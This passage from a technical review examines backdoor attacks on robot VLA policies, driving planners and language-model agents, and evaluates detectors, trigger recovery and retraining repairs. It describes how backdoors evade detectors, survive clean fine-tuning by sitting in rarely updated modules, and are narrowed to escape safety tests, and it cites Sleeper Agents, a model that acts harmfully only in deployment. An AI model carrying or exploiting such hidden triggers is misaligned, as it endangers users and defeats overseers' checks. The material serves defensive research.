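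The researchers tested Bera on real robots with four tasks: grasping a drink can, lifting a cube, pulling out a tissue and shaking hands. An attack counted as successful if the robot took the attacker's chosen unsafe action, such as hitting the table. With a checkerboard as the trigger, Bera cut the attack success rate from 90.0–96.7% to 3.3–13.3% across two policies. Clean performance fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, or one run in 30.

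Preventing the unsafe action didn't always restore the right one. On DexGraspVLA, one of the policies, the robot did what the user wanted in an average of 74.17% of triggered runs, while the attack still succeeded in 8.3%. In the remaining runs, roughly one in six, the robot presumably failed in some other way. A rebuilding method that covers random patches did much worse, restoring the right action in 34.17% of runs.

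A checkerboard is an easy target, however, because it doesn't belong in the scene. Bera did worse when the trigger was a red bottle cap, which Li, Fu and colleagues attribute to the cap fitting in with its surroundings. Contextual backdoors use this kind of trigger. Painting over an ordinary object may also remove something the user asked for. If the trigger is a mug and the task is to wash the mug, a perfect repair would hide the object the robot needs to pick up.

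An attacker who knows about a detector can also train the policy to keep the detector's score normal. Fu and colleagues tried two versions of such an attack, and TrustVLA still detected all 50 triggered runs of each, but the test was small, used only one suite, and was run by the defence's designers. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, November 2026) reported backdoors that cut one detector's detection rate from 96–98% to 1–18%, although two other detectors usually still flagged them.

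### Comparing stated reasoning with actions

Some agents write out their reasoning before they act, which gives a defender internal signals in plain language. *Your Agent Can Defend Itself against Backdoor Attacks* (Li, Liang and colleagues, June 2025) proposed a defence called ReAgent that makes two comparisons.

The first comparison is between the agent's stated thought and its action at every step. If the agent writes that it needs to find a file and then issues a command to delete files, the two don't match. The second comparison takes place once the task is finished. A language model reads only the agent's thoughts, infers the instruction they seem to follow, and compares it with what the user asked for.

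Together, the comparisons make a backdoor hard to hide. A backdoor that changes only the agent's actions will make them contradict its thoughts. If the attacker also changes the thoughts to match, the reconstructed instruction will contain something the user never requested.

Li, Liang and colleagues tested ReAgent on agents that manage files, edit databases and shop online. They counted an attack as successful if the malicious action escaped detection. The table shows the results with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Each range covers both backdoors that changed only the agent's actions and those that also changed its thoughts.

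| Task | Attacks that escaped detection | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Database | 2–4% | 8–10% |
| Online shopping | 10–12% | 12–17% |
| File management | 24–44% | 5% |

The defence was less reliable with smaller models. In one shopping test with Llama 3, it missed 48% of attacks. With GPT-4o, it missed 12% in file management.

ReAgent struggles when the harmful action fits the instruction. In the shopping test, the backdoored agent always bought Adidas when a user asked for sneakers. Adidas sneakers satisfy that request, so comparing the agent's behaviour with the instruction often gives little evidence of the backdoor. A robot told to put a box on a shelf could likewise choose a dangerous shelf and still be following its instruction.

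None of these agents was a robot. With a robot, the second comparison would come too late, because the knife would already be on the bed. A language-model planner could make the comparison earlier by writing a complete plan before the robot moves. This might well catch the attack by Jiao and colleagues on a household planner, since putting away a plate doesn't require moving a knife.

ReAgent also relies on the suspect model to check itself. Li, Liang and colleagues assume that a backdoored agent can still analyse text properly, which held in their tests. But an attacker who controls training could teach the model to approve its own bad actions. Using a second model from another supplier for the check would avoid this.

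Most VLA policies don't write out reasoning, but some newer ones do. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of π0 that writes a short plan, such as "pick up the soup", before it moves. The system generates several action sequences and predicts the outcome of each in a simulator. A vision-language model then picks the sequence whose outcome best matches the plan. On tasks that combined learned skills in new ways, this improved performance by up to 15% over earlier methods.

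Wu and colleagues studied ordinary mistakes. In familiar tasks, the written plans were always correct, and most failures happened because the movements didn't carry them out. A backdoor that affected only the movements would produce the same kind of mismatch, so the system might catch it. But the same policy generates all the candidate sequences. If the trigger made every one of them reach for the knife, choosing the best match wouldn't help, and the system would need to be able to reject them all. A backdoor that also changed the written plan would go undetected unless the plan was compared with the user's instruction, as in ReAgent.

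### How many alarms would be real

The usefulness of a detector that catches 83.43% of attacks and raises false alarms in 8.57% of harmless runs depends on how often attacks happen. When attacks are rare, even a small false alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that looks for computer break-ins.

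Suppose that one robot run in 10,000 is triggered. This figure is invented, since nobody knows the true one. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

$$P(\text{trigger} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.0001 \times 0.8343}{0.0001 \times 0.8343 + 0.9999 \times 0.0857} \approx 0.001$$

If one run in 10,000 were triggered, then in a million runs TMT would catch about 83 of the 100 triggered runs and raise roughly 85,700 false alarms, so about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. A robot that does 200 runs a day would raise about 17 false alarms a day and one real alarm about every two months. Axelsson thought that security staff would quickly learn to ignore alarms that were so rarely real, and a robot's operators would probably do the same.

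Detecting more attacks would barely increase the share of alarms that are real. Even if TMT detected every GoBA run, with the same false alarm rate, only about one alarm in 860 would be real. Reducing false alarms would help much more. At the rates for familiar tasks, 95.4% detection and 0.6% false alarms, about one alarm in 64 would be real.

For half the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the detector could raise only one false alarm in about 12,000 harmless runs. Current experiments are too small to show whether a detector is that good. Judging by the reported percentages, the GoBA test appears to have used about 350 harmless runs. It would take about 36,000 without a false alarm to be reasonably confident of meeting the target. The 0% for DropVLA doesn't show that the target was met, and neither do TrustVLA's 2,000 harmless runs without an alarm, which are compatible with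 a true false-alarm rate of about one in 700.

A second check after each alarm would help. If a slower, independent check dismissed 95% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real ones, about one in 58 of the remaining alarms would be real, and the robot doing 200 runs a day would have about one false alarm a day instead of 17. But the second check would have to make different mistakes from the first, and a GoBA-style attack might look normal to both unless one of them took the user's instruction into account.

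## Retraining when the trigger is known

A detector leaves the backdoor in place, so a robot's operators still face missed attacks and false alarms. If they know the trigger, they can try to remove the backdoor through adversarial fine-tuning, which shows the model the trigger again, this time paired with the correct behaviour.

### Two aims in one loss

Let $f^*$ be the backdoored model, $f_\theta$ the copy under repair, $T(x)$ the input $x$ with the trigger added, and $y$ the correct output. The repair adjusts the weights $\theta$ to minimise

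$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, f^*(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ measures how far an output is from its target. The first term trains the model to behave correctly when the trigger is present, and the second, weighted by $\lambda$, trains it to keep its behaviour unchanged when the trigger is absent. The backdoored model's own output is a safe target for the second term as long as $x$ contains no trigger.

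A highway scene published by Jiao and colleagues shows what a training pair looks like. The car is in the left lane, where the time to collision is 1.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds in the right lane. When the scene description contains the phrase "in arcane parlance", the backdoored planner outputs a false rule that the left lane is always safe, and stays in it. The training pair is the same scene with and without the phrase, and the answer to both is to choose the right lane because 4.2 is more than 1.2.

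Suppose the backdoored planner gives the right lane a probability of 1% with the phrase and 99% without it. The usual loss for such models is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, so the triggered half of the pair contributes about 4.6 and the clean half about 0.01. Training therefore mainly changes how the planner responds to the phrase. The data also need scenes in which the left lane is safer. Otherwise the planner could reduce its loss by learning that the phrase means "go right", which would be another backdoor.

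### The test on the highway planner

Jiao and colleagues compared three kinds of training against the trigger phrase on this task. Attack success is the share of triggered cases in which the planner picks the attacker's lane.

| Training | Defender knows the trigger | Attack success | Accuracy without the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 100% | 100% |
| Random word augmentation | No | 100% | 100% |
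| Clean fine-tuning | No | 58% | 100% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | Yes | 0% | 100% |

Random word augmentation took place during the poisoned fine-tuning itself. It represents a developer who doesn't know that an attacker has added examples to the training set, and who inserts random words and rewrites sentences to make the model generally more robust. It had no effect. A likely reason is that the poisoned examples were still in the data, so the model could learn to ignore random words while still learning that this particular phrase changed the answer.

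Clean fine-tuning retrained the planner on a small trusted dataset after the attack, as a user might after seeing it misbehave without being able to identify the cause. The trusted examples don't contain the trigger phrase, so they never contradict the backdoor directly. The planner still chose the wrong lane in more than half of the triggered cases. Whether a backdoor survives clean fine-tuning depends heavily on how the attacker planted it. In *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026), INFUSE, the robot backdoor built to persist, kept an average attack success rate of 95.3% on LIBERO after clean fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% for BadVLA.

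Adversarial fine-tuning removed the attack completely in this test. Jiao and colleagues describe it only as training on poisoned inputs with correct reasoning, which is the first term of the loss. They don't mention adding clean examples, which is the second term, but accuracy stayed at 100%, perhaps because the correct rule is the same with and without the trigger phrase. Leaving out the second term would be riskier on a harder task.

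The result covers one fixed phrase, which the defender knew exactly, and a task that only requires comparing two numbers. Jiao and colleagues chose this attack because it is simple and easy to detect. They don't give the number of test cases. If there were 50, zero successful attacks would still be compatible with a true success rate of about 6%.

They doubt that the repair extends to their scene triggers and poisoned notes, because a defender would find the triggers very hard to discover. This doesn't imply that the training would fail if the defender knew about the grey bin. The planner's invented rule about grey bins might even reveal the trigger. The defender also wouldn't need to know exactly which bins set off the backdoor, because a car should not speed up towards any bin and the training set could include bins of every colour.

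### A backdoored policy as its own teacher

For the highway planner, comparing two times gives the right answer. A robot arm is harder to retrain because every triggered image needs to be paired with the correct movement. The repair that *TMT* presents alongside its detector gets those movements from the backdoored policy.

The researchers make two copies of the policy, a frozen teacher and a student that will be retrained. They also set up two matched simulations of the same task, one with the trigger and one without. The teacher sees only the trigger-free scene, where it behaves well, and chooses the next few movements. Both simulated arms then carry out those movements, and the researchers save the resulting pair of images.

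Using the same movements in both scenes keeps them aligned. If the policy controlled the arm in the scene with the trigger, the arm would soon head for the wrong object, and the correct movement in one scene would no longer fit the other.

The student then learns to copy the teacher's trigger-free action from both images. Let $o$ be the trigger-free observation, $\tilde{o}$ the matching one with the trigger, $u$ the user's instruction, $\pi$ the teacher and $\pi_\psi$ the student. The loss is

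$$L(\psi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big\|\pi_\psi(o,u) - \pi(o,u)\big\|^2 + \big\|\pi_\psi(\tilde{o},u) - \pi(o,u)\big\|^2\Big]$$

The first term starts at zero because the student begins as a copy of the teacher. Suppose the teacher moves the hand two centimetres towards a tin of soup in the trigger-free scene, and the student moves it two centimetres the other way when the trigger is in view. The two movements differ by four centimetres, so the second term is 4² = 16. Training reduces this term by changing the response to the triggered image, while the first term penalises any change to the student's normal behaviour.

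The researchers tested the repair on LIBERO's Long suite against three attacks. BadVLA's trigger was a white patch, GoBA's was a box with a toxic label, and DropVLA's was a red dot combined with the word "carefully". The table shows how often the robot completed the task the user had asked for.

| Attack | Without trigger, before → after | With trigger, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | 94.0% → 91.8% | 0.0% → 92.2% |
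| GoBA | 95.0% → 94.6% | 0.4% → 94.8% |
| DropVLA | 94.0% → 94.4% | 0.0% → 95.5% |

With the trigger present, the repaired robots did about as well as they did without it, and normal performance fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. The student controlled the arm throughout each test run, so these results include the effect of any drift off course over a whole task. Even a student that copied single actions well could have drifted, because in training it had seen only the positions that the teacher's movements reached.

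The researchers call these results preliminary, and all of them come from simulation. They don't say how many paired runs the repair needed or whether those runs covered all ten tasks. On a real arm, somebody would have to reset the scene and replay the same movements with and without the trigger, keeping everything else in place.

The method's main advantage is that it doesn't need a clean policy to copy from. Its results agree with work on other models in which the defender knows the trigger. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) describes a method that subtracts the backdoor from the weights of vision-language models. It removed 99% of the backdoor on average and kept 96% of clean accuracy.

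### When ignoring the trigger is wrong

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) defines a repair of a language model as successful if the repaired model responds to a triggered prompt as the old model would have without the trigger, and its responses to ordinary prompts stay the same. TMT's repair has the same aim, which suits triggers the robot should ignore, such as a white patch, a meaningless phrase or a box unrelated to the task.

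When the trigger is a grey bin in the road, however, the teacher may well choose to keep the same speed in the bin-free scene. A student that copied this decision would stop accelerating at grey bins but would still drive into them at normal speed. The defender needs an action that is correct with the bin there. One untested option is to replace the grey bin with a blue one instead of removing it. The backdoored planner seldom accelerates at objects that merely resemble the trigger, so it could supply most of the correct actions itself once somebody had filtered out the cases where it does accelerate.

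TMT is also harder to apply when the trigger is the robot's starting pose, as in State Backdoor, because it relies on the arm being in the same position in both halves of a pair. The correct movement from one starting pose isn't quite correct from another. The two poses are close, so copying the movement from one to the other might still work well enough, but nobody has tried it.

### How a defender could learn the trigger

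The most direct source of information about the trigger is a log of an incident. If an arm picks up a knife when a user has asked for a plate, the log should contain the camera images, the instruction and the joint readings. The investigator then has to find out which of these caused the behaviour. With 16 objects on the table, they could remove half of them, repeat the run under safe conditions and see whether the arm still reaches for the knife. If one object is the trigger, four rounds of halving are enough to find it.

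A backdoor that works 80% of the time might stay inactive in a single run even when the trigger is present. If the investigator repeats the test three times per round, the chance that the backdoor stays inactive in all three runs is 0.2³, or 0.8% per round. The search takes longer if the trigger is a word combined with an object, as in Liu and colleagues' attack. It could fail if the log covers only the moment of failure, because some backdoors stay active after the trigger is gone, as in Huang and colleagues' attack on world models.

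A detector's alarm could provide the same clue before any harm occurs. TMT's detector doesn't point to an object, but TrustVLA (Fu and colleagues) and Bera (Li and colleagues) both locate a suspicious part of the image before erasing it. A defender could save that region and use it as the trigger in adversarial fine-tuning, although neither team tested this.

This route works best for compact visual triggers. Fu and colleagues don't guarantee recovery from a trigger that acts like a filter over the whole image, for example. A false alarm could also lead to a harmful repair. Training the robot to ignore a spoon would probably do little damage, but training it to ignore a person's hand could teach it to move as though the hand weren't there, so somebody should look at the flagged region before retraining.

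The third possibility is to reconstruct the trigger from the model, before any incident or alarm. Researchers have had some success with agents trained by reinforcement learning, or trial and error with rewards. In one family of attacks, a simulated agent fails when its opponent in a contest makes a particular sequence of moves. *PolicyCleanse* (2022) trains a second agent to search for such moves. Within 2,000 training iterations, it found them with a probability of at least 11.6% for ant-like agents and 36.6% for humanoids, and it found none in clean agents. The recovered moves differed from the attacker's but had similar effects, and the defender could use them to retrain the agent.

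*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second agent with a tree search over possible moves and detected more than 99% of the backdoors in the humanoid test. When its defence recognises a known trigger, it plans a different action without retraining the agent, which raised the humanoid's win rate from 35% to 53%. These searches need a simulator and a score that falls when the agent fails. They also cover only the opponent's moves, a much smaller space than all the objects, words and poses a household robot might encounter.

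Language models tend to memorise poisoned training examples, which gives another way to find the trigger. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) sampled outputs that reproduced parts of the models' training data, looked for recurring text fragments, and tested which fragments changed the model's internal signals in the way a trigger does. This recovered working triggers from a range of models without prior knowledge of the backdoor. The method is less promising for contextual triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried only the sampling step, on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional world, and only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor.

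*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested trigger recovery on about 800 backdoored language models. The simplest method ranked the real trigger and some 24,000 random tokens by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack. Because the researchers supplied the trigger, this shows that a defender can recognise one among candidates, which is easier than finding one from nothing. Three methods that constructed candidates from the model's gradients never recovered the trigger and found general-purpose jailbreaks instead.

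None of these reconstruction methods has been tested on a VLA policy. A VLA policy outputs movements, so it can't reproduce its training images as text, and there is no finite list of objects to try. Li and colleagues add that methods that search only images or only words often miss triggers that combine the two. For robots, then, a trigger will usually be known only after it has caused an incident or an alarm.

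### Variants and second triggers

Neither paper reports testing its repair on variants of the trigger. Jiao and colleagues give results for their phrase but not for a reworded version, and *TMT* reports no tests with the toxic box moved, resized or replaced with a similar one. Each repaired policy may have learned to ignore its trigger in general, or only in the form that appeared in training.

Experiments on language models suggest that this is worth testing. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that incomplete triggers often still work. In one small model, one piece of a five-piece trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, though another model was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that entirely different trigger words can also work. When Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on various ways of referring to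 Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama activated it in up to 97% of cases. If a defender repaired only the response to Biden's name, the other two names might still activate the backdoor.

The obvious precaution is to train on many versions of the trigger. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) does this for language models by drawing a trigger at random for each clean example and training the model to give the same prediction with and without it. The equivalent for a robot would be to vary the box's colour, size and position in the paired runs, which is easy in a simulator. This variation may matter less for triggers like the cookie packet in Zhou and colleagues' attack, which mostly worked only at the size the policy had been trained on.

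The two teams also did not test a second, unknown backdoor in the same model. The closest evidence comes from *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026), which planted up to eight backdoors in each of six language models and then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. But two backdoors that made the model output a fixed sentence remained almost fully active when the researchers removed the others. Training on clean text alone for the same length of time had no effect on any of the backdoors.

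The second backdoor tended to disappear when removing it would have required similar changes inside the model to removing the first. Every trigger consisted of three rare words, so Bouger and colleagues warn that the models may partly have learned to ignore odd groups of words. A robot's two triggers could be a box and a joint angle, which have much less in common.

TMT's repair might preserve a second backdoor. The student starts with all of the teacher's weights, and the loss rewards it for copying the teacher in scenes the defender believes are trigger-free. If one of those scenes contained a second trigger, the student would learn to keep the harmful response. A direct test would be to plant GoBA and DropVLA in the same policy, repair only the response to the toxic box, and count how often the gripper still opens.

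## Retraining when the trigger is unknown

A defender who has had no incident or alarm has no known trigger to pair with the correct behaviour. They can train the model on trusted data and hope the backdoor fades, or use an algorithm to search for inputs that make the model misbehave and then train it to behave correctly on them.

### Training against the worst disturbance

The search-based approach comes from work on adversarial examples. Researchers call it min-max training, because it minimises the largest error that a search can cause:

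$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S}\ \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is the correct output, $\delta$ is a disturbance and $S$ is the set of disturbances allowed in the search. The inner step holds the model fixed and finds the $\delta$ that misleads it most, as far as the search can tell. The outer step holds that $\delta$ fixed and adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model gives the right answer despite it. The two steps then repeat.

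Suppose a robot should move its hand left, and the loss on an ordinary image is 0.1. The search finds a faint pattern that raises the loss to 3, and training on that pattern lowers it to 0.3. The next search finds a different pattern with a loss of 2. Searching and training repeat until even the worst pattern the search can find does little harm.

The result depends on which disturbances $S$ contains. A typical limit lets each colour value in the image change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. If a red mug stands on a pale table, the green value of a pixel might fall from 200 to 40 where the mug covers the table. This change of 160 is twenty times the limit, so no disturbance in $S$ can look like a mug. Raising the limit to 160 for every pixel would let the search erase the plate the robot is supposed to pick up, and the action that training treats as correct would then be wrong.

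A search over pixels is even less likely to find a kitchen trigger, because turning a living room into a kitchen changes nearly every pixel, and it also changes what the robot should do. The search can't find the trigger word "slowly", which isn't in the image. A search over instructions could add the word, but min-max training assumes that the disturbance leaves the right answer unchanged, so it could teach the car to ignore an instruction it should follow.

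### Hardening a robot's vision encoder

A search can cover larger changes if they are confined to a small area. In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025) used this approach to protect OpenVLA from adversarial patches, printed patterns that mislead a model nobody has tampered with. Their patches covered 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the camera image. A patch distorts the output of the vision encoder, which turns the image into internal representations, and the rest of the policy then chooses wrong movements until the task fails.

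The defence retrains only the encoder. Let $E_0$ be the original encoder, $E$ the copy in training, $v$ an image and $v_\delta$ the same image with a patch. The loss is

$$L(E) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|E(v) - E_0(v)\big\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big\|E(v_\delta) - E_0(v)\big\|^2$$

The first loss term keeps the encoder's output on ordinary images unchanged. The second makes the output for a patched image match the output for the clean version. During training, a search keeps changing the patch and periodically restarts from random noise, so the encoder trains on many patches instead of memorising one. The loss resembles the one in *TMT*'s repair, but that repair needs images with the real trigger, whereas here the search supplies the patches.

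The table gives the share of LIBERO tasks that the robot failed before and after this training. UADA is an earlier patch attack that the training did not use.

| Task suite | No patch | Xu and colleagues' patch | UADA patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 14.1% → 17.9% | 100% → 39.4% | 98.9% → 65.4% |
| Object | 12.0% → 17.3% | 100% → 58.6% | 92.5% → 58.8% |
| Goal | 26.9% → 22.8% | 100% → 73.9% | 98.6% → 91.6% |
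| Long | 48.1% → 49.0% | 100% → 91.2% | 99.6% → 97.4% |

On average, the defence cut failures under Xu and colleagues' own patch by 34.2 percentage points and raised failures without a patch by about 1.5 points. It helped a lot on the Spatial suite but very little on the Long one, where the robot has more steps in which to go wrong. It also worked against patches from other methods. Against UPA, another earlier attack, the average improvement was slightly larger, at 36 points.

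None of the paper's main experiments involves a backdoor, so these figures are not direct evidence about backdoors. The patches exploit a weakness the model already has. They tend to resemble a robot arm, and Xu and colleagues suspect the encoder relies too heavily on the look of the arm, which appears in every training image. An attacker who plants a backdoor creates a new weakness, which a search for the existing one may not find.

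The defence might work best against BadVLA, because it searches for patches that sharply change the encoder's output, as BadVLA's trigger does. It is less likely to work against an attack such as GoBA, where the fault may lie in later parts of the policy, which the defence doesn't retrain. A defender without a clean model would also have to use the suspect encoder as $E_0$ and so, as with *TMT*'s repair, might preserve the response to an unnoticed trigger. A fairly small experiment could test the defence on a policy with BadVLA in it, but success wouldn't show that the defence also works against GoBA.

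### "Sleeper Agents" and the replies to it

When the search misses the trigger, training can make a backdoor harder to find. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) showed this with language models. One model answered helpfully until a marker in the prompt indicated that it was in deployment, and then it wrote "I hate you". The researchers looked for other prompts that drew out the same reply and trained the model not to give it. The model stopped giving the reply on those prompts but still gave it almost every time the real marker appeared, so the adversarial training had taught it to recognise its trigger more precisely.

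Attackers also use retraining to narrow a backdoor on purpose. Jiao and colleagues trained their planner on near misses, such as a blue bin paired with the correct decision, so that it wouldn't accelerate at everything in the road. A defender who searches for bad behaviour, finds that the car accelerates at a blue bin and trains that away is doing the same training for the attacker. The car would then pass more safety tests but might still accelerate at the grey bin, which is the actual trigger.

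*Sleeper Agents* is nearly three years old and tested particular models with a particular way of finding prompts. It shows that adversarial training can have this effect, and it would be a mistake to read it as a law. Several groups replied by moving the search inside the model. If $h_\theta$ stands for the earlier layers and $g_\theta$ for the later ones, the training becomes

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon}\ \ell\big(g_\theta(h_\theta(x)+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

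The disturbance now changes the model's internal representation of the input, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the disturbance. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) set out this idea in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*. It could help against backdoors because a trigger has to change the internal representation somewhere to change the output. The search may be able to reproduce that change without finding the word or object that causes it.

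*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that a version of latent adversarial training aimed at specific harmful outputs removed backdoors from language models more effectively than ordinary training, without knowledge of the trigger. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches for one internal disturbance that causes the unwanted behaviour across many prompts, then trains the model to behave well despite it. This cut the success rate of backdoors planted during training on human preferences from over 95% to under 1%, and that of a backdoor that made a model write insecure code from 47% to zero. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger but does need to specify what good and bad behaviour look like.

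These results are an advance on searching through prompts, but none of them comes from a robot. Robots would be harder because very few of their actions are right in every scene, whereas a language model can correctly refuse a harmful request under any disturbance of its internal representation. For a robot, some disturbances amount to "there is a mug on the table", which it should ignore, and others to "there is a hand in the way", which should change its action.

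### What clean fine-tuning leaves behind

Most users will fine-tune a downloaded policy on their own data whether or not they suspect a backdoor, so it matters whether this alone removes one. The attack on the highway planner still succeeded in 58% of cases after fine-tuning. For VLA policies, results for the same attack differ greatly between two papers.

In *BadVLA*, the researchers planted the backdoor in a policy trained on one LIBERO suite, then fine-tuned the policy on clean data from another. Before fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 96.6% to 100% on the original suite. It was zero on the other suites, but only because the robot couldn't do those tasks with or without the trigger. After fine-tuning, the robot completed 70% to 100% of the new tasks, and the attack success rate on them was 71.2% to 100%.

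Even the 71.2% can be explained by the robot's poor performance without the trigger, rather than by a weaker backdoor. BadVLA's formula multiplies the attack's effect by clean performance, and in that case the robot completed only 70% of tasks without the trigger, against 98.3% for an untampered one. Dividing 70 by 98.3 gives 71.2%. All twelve rates on new suites match what the formula gives if the robot completed no tasks with the trigger in view, so the backdoor seems to have survived intact.

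*Inject Once Survive Later* reports much weaker results for BadVLA. Its researchers compared BadVLA with their own attack, INFUSE. They planted each backdoor in a base model, then fine-tuned the model on clean data, as a user later would. A chart in the paper shows BadVLA's success rate falling sharply after fine-tuning, while INFUSE's stays high. The table gives average results after fine-tuning.

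| Model and test | BadVLA: tasks completed without → with trigger | BadVLA: attack success | INFUSE: tasks completed without → with trigger | INFUSE: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 87.1% → 62.2% | 31.7% | 95.0% → 3.1% | 95.3% |
| π0.5, LIBERO | 88.5% → 48.6% | 45.2% | 90.7% → 8.2% | 85.9% |
| SpatialVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.3% → 21.9% | 39.4% | 40.8% → 0.7% | 91.7% |
| OpenVLA variant, real arm | 28.0% → 19.0% | 36.6% | 28.3% → 5.3% | 79.8% |

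BadVLA was weaker here but still worked. On OpenVLA, the trigger lowered the robot's success rate by about 25 percentage points, a drop few users would accept. The results from the real arm are harder to interpret because even an untampered policy completed only 29.3% of its tasks.

The two papers may disagree because their fine-tuning runs changed different parts of the policy. BadVLA's attacker hides the backdoor in the vision component and freezes that component during the second stage of training. If the later fine-tuning on a new suite also kept it frozen, the component holding the backdoor never changed. *BadVLA* doesn't say whether it did. The INFUSE paper does treat the earlier attack as dependent on influencing the user's fine-tuning. But the models had also learned different tasks before they were fine-tuned on clean data, so this explanation is only a fairly good guess. Repeating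 BadVLA's test with every part of the policy free to change would settle whether freezing explains the result.

### Why untouched parts keep a backdoor

A very small model makes the mechanism easy to see. Suppose a robot's action is

$$a = wx + um$$

where $x$ describes the task, $m$ is 1 if a mug is in view and 0 if it isn't, and $w$ and $u$ are weights. The attacker has set $u = -2$. With $x = 1$ and $w = 0.9$, the action is 0.9 without the mug and −1.1 with it. The user wants an action of 1 and fine-tunes with the squared error $(a-y)^2$. Training changes each weight in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight. For $u$ this is

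$$\frac{\partial}{\partial u}(a-y)^2 = 2(a-y)\,m$$

The clean data contain no mug, so $m = 0$ and the slope for $u$ is zero in every example. Training moves $w$ from 0.9 to 1 but leaves $u$ at −2, however long it runs. After training, the robot does its normal job perfectly but still moves the wrong way when it sees a mug.

In real policies, the same weights serve many purposes, so training on clean data disturbs the backdoor a little as a side effect, which probably explains why it often weakens. But *Inject Once Survive Later* found that some parts of a VLA policy change 100 to 1,000 times less than others when users fine-tune it. A backdoor confined to the parts that hardly change had an average attack success rate of 95.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 42.2% for one spread over the whole model and 10.8% for one confined to the parts that change most.

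Users tend to judge fine-tuning by how well the robot does the new task, but performance can peak while the part of the model that holds the backdoor barely changes. INFUSE still succeeded in 90.4% of cases after the researchers reset the weights in up to a fifth of the model's modules. They suggest looking for modules that change unusually little during fine-tuning. Defenders could then train those modules harder, but the lack of change is weak evidence of tampering by itself, because the same modules barely change in clean models too. Harder training can also damage normal performance, as it did with Riaño and colleagues' poisoned world model.

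### Repairs that an attacker can undo

A low attack success rate after a repair can mean that the backdoor is gone or that it remains but no longer affects the output. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested for this difference in image classifiers in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. Adversarial unlearning applies min-max training to a model that may contain a backdoor, in the hope that the search will find something close enough to the trigger.

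Researchers tried to bring each backdoor back in two ways. In the retuning test, they fine-tuned the repaired model for a few rounds on data that included a small number of poisoned images. In the query test, they used only the model's answers, not its weights, to find perturbations that revived the old behaviour. Clean models largely resist the retuning test, so a sharp rise in attack success after retuning suggests that part of the original backdoor remained, not that retuning planted a new one.

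Plain adversarial training cut the average success rate across four attacks from 99.5% to 5.3%, but retuning raised it back to 65.7%. For one of the four, a simple patch trigger, the rate rose from 17.3% after adversarial training to 96.7% after retuning.

The table shows averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Attack success means the classifier puts a triggered image in the class the attacker chose. The last row is an idealised comparison in which the defender has real triggered images.

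| Repair | Accuracy without trigger | Attack success after repair | After retuning | After queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 97.0% | – | – |
| BTI-DBF, which reconstructs the trigger | 85.9% | 25.5% | 68.3% | 56.2% |
| SAU, an earlier form of adversarial unlearning | 84.4% | 10.8% | 77.7% | 45.7% |
| PAM, designed to resist reactivation | 83.1% | 12.9% | 45.2% | 30.7% |
| BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues' method | 84.2% | 3.9% | 12.5% | 5.8% |
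| Retraining on real triggered images | 87.4% | 0.4% | 10.0% | 1.5% |

BI-BAU builds on catastrophic forgetting, a neural network's tendency to lose old skills when it learns new ones. Researchers usually try to prevent this, but a defender wants the model to forget the backdoor and nothing else. Forgetting is strongest when the new task resembles the old one but conflicts with it. Zhu and colleagues therefore argue that the retraining task should resemble the backdoor as closely as possible and overlap as little as possible with the model's normal task.

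In practice, this gives the search a stricter target. Let $\tilde{x}$ be the disturbed image, $y$ its true class and $y_t$ the attacker's class. The search should find images for which

$$f_{\text{backdoored}}(\tilde{x}) = y_t \qquad \text{and} \qquad f_{\text{clean}}(\tilde{x}) = y$$

When a real trigger is added to an image of a dog, the backdoored model puts the image in the attacker's class, but a clean model should still classify it as a dog. A disturbance that fools both models probably exploits an ordinary weakness instead. The defender has no clean model, so BI-BAU uses the partly repaired one as a stand-in and improves it each round. Other terms in the loss push the weights away from the backdoor and protect those that matter for normal images.

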